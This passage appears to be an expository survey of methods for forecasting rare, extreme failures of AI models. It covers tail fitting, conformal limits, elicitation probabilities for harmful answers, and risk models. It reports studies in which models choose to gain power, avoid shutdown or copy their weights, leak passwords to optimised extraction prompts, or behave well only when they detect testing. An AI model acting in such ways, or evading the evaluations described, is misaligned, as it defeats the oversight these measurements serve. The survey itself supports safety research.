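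The hardest condition to defend for AI is that no new mechanism produces the losses beyond the data. Suppose the worked example with ξ = 0 measures harm in deaths, and the system also has the failure from the earlier example, which kills 8 billion people once in 100 million uses. That failure adds an average of 80 deaths per use, but a sample of 10,000 cases will almost certainly miss it, so the fit still puts the contribution of large losses at 0.02 deaths per use. The limit theorem does not prevent this error, because it describes what happens as the threshold rises towards the largest possible loss, and the sample contains no losses in that region.

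Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, likewise argue that forecasts of an AI model's worst behaviour can be far too low if testing misses a rare kind of input. The heatwave may also have had a new contributing cause. Days earlier, a band of moist air over the Pacific had released heat that warmed the air before it reached the coast. When one group added the 2021 temperatures to its data, the extreme value distribution no longer fitted at many stations.

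A tester can support this condition with an argument about what causes the losses. Extrapolation is reasonable, for example, if the largest losses in the sample are failed payments and a larger loss would just be a larger failed payment. But failed payments provide no evidence about how often the same agent would help someone design a pathogen.

### Extreme conformal prediction

Much like the earlier method for quantiles, ordinary conformal prediction uses one of the largest losses in the calibration data as an upper limit on the next loss. With 999 cases, it cannot provide a finite limit that only 1 loss in 10,000 would exceed, so it returns infinity.

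Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, replace the infinite answer with an extrapolated one. They first train a model to predict a level that the actual value should almost never exceed, such as a very high value for tomorrow's river flow. On separate calibration data, they record how far each actual value lies above or below its predicted level. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 5% of these differences and use it to compute a confidence interval for an even higher quantile of the differences. They add the upper end of that interval to the model's prediction to get the extrapolated answer.

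The guarantee comes from multiplying two probabilities. Suppose the interval contains the true level with probability at least 1 − p₂, and the next difference stays below the true level with probability 1 − p₁. Because the next case is independent of the calibration data, its difference stays below the upper end of the interval with probability at least (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). To allow one miss in 10,000, the method can set both p₁ and p₂ to about 1 in 20,000, which requires an interval that misses the true level for at most one in 20,000 calibration datasets.

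Pasche and colleagues say that their method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, and that none is possible beyond the range of the data without further assumptions. The interval is guaranteed to be that reliable only in the limit of infinite calibration data, and under conditions on the tail.

Their simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and target miss rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The generalised Pareto estimate often gave limits that were too low when used without a confidence interval. The most cautious type of interval met the target in every setting when the underlying predictions were exactly right, and fell slightly short in one setting when they came from a neural network. With 1,000 cases and the strictest target, the computation had numerical problems in 85% of runs.

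They also tested the method on the river Aare in Bern, with ten years of data for calibration and 38 years for testing. At the strictest level, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, they expected 1.4 misses over the whole test, and the extrapolated limits met the target for every prediction model. But the test's roughly 13,900 days are too few to confirm that rate. Even with no misses, the rule of three would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 4,600.

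Like other limits on quantiles, this one does not restrict how large the losses beyond it can be. To limit average harm, the tester would also have to show that ξ is below 1 and find an upper limit for σ/(1 − ξ), which requires the same extrapolation. Pasche and colleagues also excluded data after 1999 from the river test because the flow pattern had changed so much.

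## How well have these methods predicted rare failures of AI models?

Researchers can test extrapolation on AI models by making a forecast from a small set of prompts and checking it on a much larger set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used a few hundred prompts to predict how language models would behave on tens of thousands.

A tester who records only failures learns little from a small evaluation in which, for example, a model refuses all 900 requests for dangerous instructions. But a language model's output is partly random, so a prompt it refused once may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measure this chance for every prompt and call it the prompt's elicitation probability. These probabilities vary from prompt to prompt, so a tester can extrapolate from them before seeing any failures.

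### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It uses only the ten highest scores. In an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, roughly one prompt in 1,000 reaches the top score, two in 1,000 reach the second, and so on. The tester plots the ten scores against the logarithms of these shares and fits a straight line. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, the tester extends the line to a share of one in 100,000, reads off the score and converts it back into a probability.

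A straight line on this plot means that the tail of the scores falls exponentially, so the method in effect sets the shape parameter ξ to 0. An estimate of ξ from ten points would be very uncertain, but fixing ξ at 0 makes the forecast wrong if the true tail is not exponential.

In this invented example, the evaluation supplies the first two rows and the line supplies the rest:

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability that they reach |
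|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% |

The first two probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. In each later row, the exponent is two-thirds of the previous one, so the forecast keeps rising but can never exceed 1.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested models on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and the base models Anthropic developed them from. In most tests, the researchers used one specific sentence as the harmful answer because they could compute its probability with a single run of the model.

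They compared the line with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Error with the line | Error with the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
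| Chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but a few very bad forecasts probably account for much of it. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Low forecasts matter because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

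In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword from the instructions. The predictions were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

They also forecast misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy its own weights elsewhere. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer most needs a forecast when no instruction in the evaluation has made the bad option the more likely one. In those cases the line had only a small advantage, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

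These deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluations. Going from 1,000 prompts to the ten billion that people might send in a day would mean extrapolating across seven orders of magnitude. The evaluation and deployment prompts also came from the same source, and nobody adapted the prompts to the model's answers, as a real attacker would.

### Why a forecast can be too low

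Schwarzer and Niekum split the error in forecasting the highest score into three main parts.

The first is noise from the choice of evaluation prompts. It has the same distribution for every model, apart from scale. With ten points, it tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale, that score is rarer on average. Overestimating how common high scores are makes the extended line climb too fast.

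The second is curvature. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly with rarity than a straight line predicts, and too low if they rise faster.

The third comes from rare kinds of input that the evaluation happens to miss. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. If the evaluation contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts. This is the same mixture as in the proof of the Bahadur–Savage theorem, with a probability in place of a number of deaths.

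Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

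This result weakens the case for relying on the line in practice. In the earlier experiments, one model wrote all the prompts for each substance from a single instruction, so they probably resembled each other much more than real users' prompts do. An offensive first word is a mild failure, but there is no evidence that more serious failures would be easier to forecast.

### Training a model to fail predictably

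A forecasting method that uses only common prompts cannot work if the scores on those prompts carry no information about the scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its highest scores are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment set, forecast the highest scores in the deployment set from the evaluation set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

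A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more likely to fail. In a trial without protection against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any correction that would work by raising an input's risk score.

They tested it in two artificial settings. In the password game, a small language model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. In the gridworld, an agent must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. Both contain a rare, dangerous type of input that a small evaluation usually misses. The table compares the method with direct training against failure. The "correction" adjusts a forecast using a formula learned from earlier errors.

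| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Rare kind of input | Prompts that a search algorithm optimised to extract the password (0.32%) | Layouts with many traps (about 0.15%) |
| Inputs in evaluation and deployment | 44 and 891 | 96 and 1,920 |
| Reduction in squared error, new method | About 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Same, with correction | About 75-fold | 52-fold |
| Reduction in squared error, direct training | Less than 6-fold | 15-fold |
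| Same, with correction | Less than 6-fold | 26-fold |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction means the typical error shrank about eightfold, and a 14-fold reduction means it shrank about fourfold.

The password result has limited use because both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and nobody needs an accurate forecast of a leak that unlikely. A second version of the method, which changes the model as little as possible, is a better guide to what to expect when some danger remains. It lowered the highest leak probability by an average of 2.6 orders of magnitude and cut the squared forecast error 4.4-fold, roughly halving the typical error. On the toxic prompts, the squared error fell 3.2-fold, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training.

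As a side effect, the models in the first runs on toxic prompts stopped giving normal replies. The researchers fixed this in the second version by penalising changes at the first word of the reply instead of at an earlier marker. A model might also learn to leak the password later in its reply, where the score does not measure it. The researchers checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word or word fragment, while the trained models leaked it in none.

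The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. A more basic limit is that the training sets contained the optimised prompts and the layouts full of traps. The method can therefore make a model predictable on rare inputs that its developer already knows how to produce, but there is no evidence that it works for kinds of input nobody has thought of.

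### The chance of a harmful answer to one question

A forecast across prompts needs the probability that each prompt elicits a harmful answer. The probability of one fixed sentence isn't enough, because the model could give the same information in other words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful answer to a given question, using a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

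They first asked five open models 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. They sampled 10,000 answers to each question and compared the results with the single answer that a model gives when it always picks the likeliest next word:

| Model | Questions with a harmful single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
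| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would appear equally safe in a test with one answer per question. If none of 10,000 answers to a question are harmful, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the probability of a harmful answer, at 95% confidence.

Sampling this many answers takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a long-established technique. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then give each harmful answer less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. An answer that the altered version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates agreed well with those from direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.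 About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

Such an estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every answer that the original can. If the altered model seldom fails in one of the ways that the original does, most estimates will be too low. The check against 10,000 direct samples also does not test estimates of much smaller probabilities. For one question to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to confirm by sampling.

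Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also measure failures where they are common and work back to the original rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement. They estimated probabilities as low as about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled answers, where direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands. The failures they studied included insecure lines of code. Reweighting alone worked well when a failure had only one form, but was sometimes far off when it had several. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one, and shift effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to become harmful.

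Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 questions, this probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability went from about one in a million to 19%.

They then used 30% of these 7,725 rewordings to forecast the other 70%. If a share s of questions has a probability of harm below some threshold, the chance that all n new questions stay below it is sⁿ. The forecasts matched the results closely. But the researchers appear to have assigned rewordings to the two groups at random, so nearly every original question would have had rewordings in both. That would make the test much easier than predicting the answers to questions on new subjects.

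### Estimating failures without finding one

These sampling methods need some version of the failure to occur during testing, so they could miss failures in a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic output from a network's internal workings, without finding an input that causes one. For example, suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active for 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

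Assuming that values inside a network are independent is risky. The centre, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a network that computes the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two results match. The results always match, but a layer-by-layer estimate that doesn't track how the first value was computed treats them as two separate coin tosses and puts the probability of a match at 50%.

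*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reported the first experiments, which used language models with one, two and four layers. It tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model produce a particular word or word fragment. The true probabilities, measured with about four billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but each method could use only about 65,000 runs. Methods that searched for inputs causing the output did best, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. Both did better than plain sampling.

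*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, the searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero, while the best of the earlier extrapolation methods tended to estimate too high. The paper's new method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tended to estimate too high. A regulator concerned about catastrophe would probably prefer an overestimate to an estimate of zero.

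By 2026, the Alignment Research Center had a method that beats sampling in one special case, simple networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate approximately how the values inside such a network vary, layer by layer, without running it on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was larger for rare events. The centre's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the error was sometimes below 30% for events so rare that finding one by sampling would take, on average, 100 times as much computation as the method used.

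The Bahadur–Savage theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers methods that use only a sample of losses, and a network's weights are extra information. But the networks in these experiments were untrained, with random weights. The centre expects estimation to be much harder for trained networks, and it acknowledged in its 2024 proposal that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general. It hopes for estimates good enough to reveal a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe.

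### Probabilities of failure and amounts of harm

In almost all the language-model experiments, the researchers estimate how often a model fails or how close it comes to failing. Jones and colleagues use the probability of a sentence or a keyword, Angell and colleagues count an answer as a failure if the judge scores it above a fixed threshold, and the Alignment Research Center's 2024 proposal treats catastrophe as an event that either happens or does not. None of these quantities can exceed 1, so the extrapolation never involves a loss of unknown size.

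Like any count of bad events, a forecast of how often a model fails does not measure the harm per failure. Suppose a developer forecasts that one answer in ten million will contain working instructions for a poison, and the forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten. Most people who receive the instructions may do nothing with them, but one might kill thousands. The average harm per answer could then be uncertain by far more than a factor of ten, and better forecasts of what the model writes would not narrow that uncertainty.

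The method for networks with random weights could in principle account for severity, because it estimates an average loss, and that loss can take values other than 0 and 1. The centre mentions a rare event with a very high loss as a case where sampling would fail but its approach might work. Someone would first have to write a formula for the harm from each output. That is feasible for a board game or a simulated machine, but nobody has such a formula for advice that a stranger may or may not follow.

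Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, comes closer to measuring the amount of harm, because the designer of a simulation can assign a cost to each unsafe step. Most methods keep the average total cost of a run below a limit, which still allows many individual runs to exceed it. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the runs with above-average cost and require an extreme quantile of the cost to stay below the limit.

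They tested this on simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles or obey a speed limit, with a cost limit of 25 per run. They report no violations once the agent had learned to stay within the limit, and rewards comparable to those of a method that limits only the average cost. However, the curves show only averages and standard deviations over six repetitions of the training, so single runs may still have exceeded 25.

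The tail fit is rough. Gao and colleagues set the threshold at the average cost, although the theory requires a high threshold, and they acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are close to normal ones. They used about 20 costs for each fit. By the large-sample formula for the standard error, an estimate of ξ = 0 from 20 exceedances is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.4. In one task, ten costs per fit were enough to keep the agent within the limit, so the extra safety margin may have contributed more to the success than an accurate tail did. When the researchers replaced the fitted tail with a constant quantile, the agent still met the limit but earned less reward.

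Schwarzer and Niekum cite a 2025 method by Parisa Davar, Frédéric Godin and José Garrido that instead estimates the CVaR of the total cost during training, so it also accounts for how large the most extreme costs are.

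## How do estimates of total AI risk treat the largest losses?

An analyst estimating harm from a model's failure rate also needs to know how many people will try to exploit the failures, how often they will succeed and how much damage each success will do. Risk models multiply these quantities along a scenario, a chain of steps from an AI system's capability to a loss.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models of cyberattacks, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Each model has four factors, shown here with invented numbers:

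| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Average damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $300 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the total triples.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the previous steps succeeded. Suppose an attacker has to enter a network, take control of it and encrypt the files. If those chances are 50%, 40% and 25%, the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time. Murray and colleagues took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that a single failed step ends the attack.

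### Numbers from experts and a language model

The figures without AI came mainly from past incidents and published statistics. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts to imagine attackers with unrestricted use of a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasoning and revised their answers. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value without AI, apparently overlooking that baseline.

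This process takes weeks or months, so the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The estimates for the other eight scenarios came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was prompted to play five different experts.

In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when estimates are multiplied, so three factors that are each 70% too low give a product that is 97% too low. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. The tail of the experts' estimates also grew heavier as AI capability rose, while the model's showed no clear pattern.

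The best AI models of 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues say it fell because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and because the model often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. Part of the apparent fall therefore came from giving less weight to extreme values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

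### How the largest losses drop out

For damage and other quantities without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues fitted each expert's answers with a PERT distribution, a curve with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

The model therefore has a largest possible value, but that value comes from fitting a curve to an expert's range, not from an argument about how much damage can occur.

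Suppose the estimate of average damage without AI ranges from $0.5 million to $20 million, with a most likely value of $1 million. Its mean is about $4.1 million. If the estimate with AI ranges from $0.5 million to $3 million, with a most likely value of $1.2 million, its mean is about $1.4 million. The most likely value is 20% higher with AI, but the mean is about two-thirds lower because the top of the range is lower.

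The range describes uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies from one attack to the next. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 spreads around the world and costs $50 billion. Such attacks add $5 million to the average, which puts it above the second range. An expert who thinks mainly of ordinary attacks would miss this, and the simulation could never draw the true average.

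Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, that rare catastrophes may make up a substantial part of expected harm, and that experts find such events hard to judge intuitively. They recommend modelling the tail separately and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount. Their method also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack, because these have no baseline to multiply.

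### Rules that do not depend on a probability

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power and aviation with cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilistic estimates of the overall risk with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events.

A deterministic requirement applies no matter how unlikely the event seems. Nuclear operators must show that a plant can withstand a fixed list of accidents, such as the break of a large coolant pipe. They also estimate how often combinations of failures would damage the core. Airliners must be designed so that no single failure would cause a catastrophe, even one that engineers calculate would happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

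Such rules protect against errors in an event's estimated frequency, but only if the event is on the list. The tsunami that hit the Fukushima plant in 2011 was more than twice as high as the one the plant was designed to withstand.

Touzet and colleagues want both approaches for AI. In one arrangement they describe, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The deterministic part is harder because engineers can trace how a valve or a wing spar works, but nobody has a full account of what the billions of numbers set by training do inside an AI model. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

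### Pricing events that have not happened

Insurers often model the total loss in a year as Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where both the number of events, N, and the loss from each event, Zᵢ, are random. When the sizes of the losses do not depend on N, the expected total is the expected number of events times the average loss per event.

Carpenter and colleagues use this model for catastrophic AI risk. The same expected loss can hide very different risks:

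| Events per year, on average | Loss per event | Expected annual loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 million | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 0.01 | $500 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion |

An analyst with a 20-year record has about an 82% chance of seeing no event of the second kind, and would then estimate its annual cost at zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least $25 billion a year, which is at least five times too high. These errors cancel when averaged over all possible histories, but if the event has not happened yet, the analyst's estimate is too low.

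Carpenter and colleagues calculate this bias for events that people could imagine but have not observed. If an analyst who uses only the record has a probability π of taking such an event into account anyway, the estimate is too low on average by

(1 − π) × frequency × average loss.

For the $500 billion event and π = 0.2, this is $4 billion a year. The formula compares the analyst's estimate with that of someone who has deliberately imagined the event and put a dollar figure on it. The result measures how much including the event changes the estimate, but the second estimate is more accurate only if that figure is roughly right. Both estimates omit events that nobody has imagined.

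Carpenter and colleagues propose repeated rounds of "dark speculation" to move events from the unimagined to the imagined group. A group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Separate underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate the catastrophe's probability and cost. An agency then adds the result to the running total, publishes it and commissions another story.

The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the amount of explosive and the wind. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent, then contaminates subway carriages that 5,000 people ride in.

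The detail makes the damage easier to estimate and shows where someone could have intervened. Keeping the writers and underwriters separate also allows an underwriter to give a vivid story a very low probability. Without that check, one sufficiently terrible story could make up most of the total.

### Can invented scenarios pin down a tail?

Scenarios can show that the risk is higher than the historical record suggests. If the scenarios do not overlap and their estimates are right, each new one raises the total, so the sum is a lower limit on expected harm. Setting an upper limit would require knowing something about the scenarios nobody has written yet.

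With a heavy tail, the missing part can be large. If deaths follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, running from 1,000 to 8 billion deaths, every tenfold range of death tolls contributes equally to the expected deaths. Scenarios that fully covered the range from 1,000 to a million deaths would then capture about 43% of the expected deaths. With the index of about 0.6 fitted to epidemics, each tenfold range contributes 2.5 times as much as the one below it, so the same scenarios would capture far less.

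A detailed scenario also describes an attack of only one size. The subway scenario caps direct exposure at 5,000 people, which helps an underwriter price it but doesn't show how often an attack would expose 50,000. To learn about the tail, the writers would have to vary the scale of the same attack, and the underwriters would have to judge how quickly the probability falls as the scale grows, which is what the tail index measures.

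The estimates are hard to check because, as Carpenter and colleagues note, an underwriter who prices an imagined event has no observed loss to compare it with. They model the errors as random amounts that average zero, so the errors make the expected loss less certain but don't change it. But errors about rare events are often multiplicative. If half of the estimates are ten times too high and half are ten times too low, their average is about five times the true value. If the underwriters all overlook the same thing, more rounds of estimation will repeat the error.

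The model also assumes that the average loss per event is finite, so it cannot be used to check whether the tail is heavy enough to make that average infinite. Carpenter and colleagues suggest testing the approach by seeing whether it helps decision-makers in practice. It could, for instance, help a government find a weak point in a city's defences even if the estimated total were badly wrong.

### When the model itself may be wrong

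A risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report putting the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

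Suppose the report's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹, there is a 1% chance that its model is wrong, and the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻³ if it is. The case where the model is right adds about 10⁻⁹ to the overall probability, and the case where it is wrong adds 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵. The overall probability is therefore about 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the report's estimate. With 8 billion lives at stake, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to 80,000.

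Model error matters most for the tiny probabilities that arguments about extreme losses usually depend on. It matters less for moderate probabilities. If the report's estimate had been 10%, the same correction would have changed it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists estimated a chance of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is over a million times the estimate.

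The safety argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this only after the collider had run for five years. Their own estimate of the risk was even lower, at under 10⁻¹² per year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the later Large Hadron Collider in a talk, but the chance of an arithmetic error is far higher than that.

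### Are the correction's own numbers worth anything?

The 1% and the 10⁻³ in the worked example are guesses. Ord and colleagues offer some evidence for the first, the chance that an argument is flawed. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases. These rates concern other kinds of work, but they make a one-in-a-billion chance of a flawed argument hard to believe.

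The chance of catastrophe under a wrong model has much less support. Ord and colleagues call it the most difficult part to estimate, but argue that crude numbers are enough to show the problem. Using the report's 10⁻⁹ unchanged is also a guess, because it assumes the second term is negligible. With a 1% chance of error, the second term stays below 10⁻⁹ only if the chance of catastrophe under a wrong model is below one in 10 million, so anyone defending the report has to argue for that figure.

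*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers often have to derive imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and that they cannot avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice.

These replies undermine the 10⁻⁹ figure, but they don't establish the 10⁻⁵ figure, because changing the second guess from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ lowers the answer to about 10⁻⁷. The argument is therefore better for exposing false confidence than for producing an estimate. It also doesn't justify banning everything that might conceivably end the world. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of causing a disaster and seems just as likely to cause one as not dropping it.

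A second, independent argument can reduce the risk that remains because the first may be wrong. If each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, both fail once in 10,000 cases, and the risk in the worked example falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁷. Physicists supported the safety of the Large Hadron Collider with three arguments about black holes, each of which applies if the previous one fails. Two arguments for an AI model's safety would offer less protection if both relied on the same tests, because a model that behaved differently during testing could invalidate both.

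The same reasoning applies to a bound on harm, B. A guarantee's error probability, δ, covers unlucky samples but not a wrong value of B. Suppose a developer proves that the average loss is at most $1 per use, but there is a 1% chance that B is wrong and the true average is $1,000. The expected loss could then be about $11 per use. If the average loss is infinite when B is wrong, the expected loss is infinite too, however small that chance is.

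### Low risk because of limited capability

AI developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk often rest on judgement. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its case about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, on eight claims. It calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment. Another claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient, which amounts to saying that it has not missed any important route to catastrophe.

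Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for the evaluator METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made the models safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

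Limited capability acts as an informal bound on losses, since a model that cannot carry out an attack cannot cause the losses that require it. This argument does not require estimating the tail of the loss distribution, but it does not supply a value for B, and it weakens as models improve. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

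Anthropic provided extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

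## Can harm be kept below a limit by design, contract or law?

Even when a system is capable of great harm, developers and their customers can limit how much money and which files it can access, and which actions it can take without a person's consent. A restriction that works provides the upper bound B on harm, which testing cannot establish.

### An agent that can move $10,000 a day

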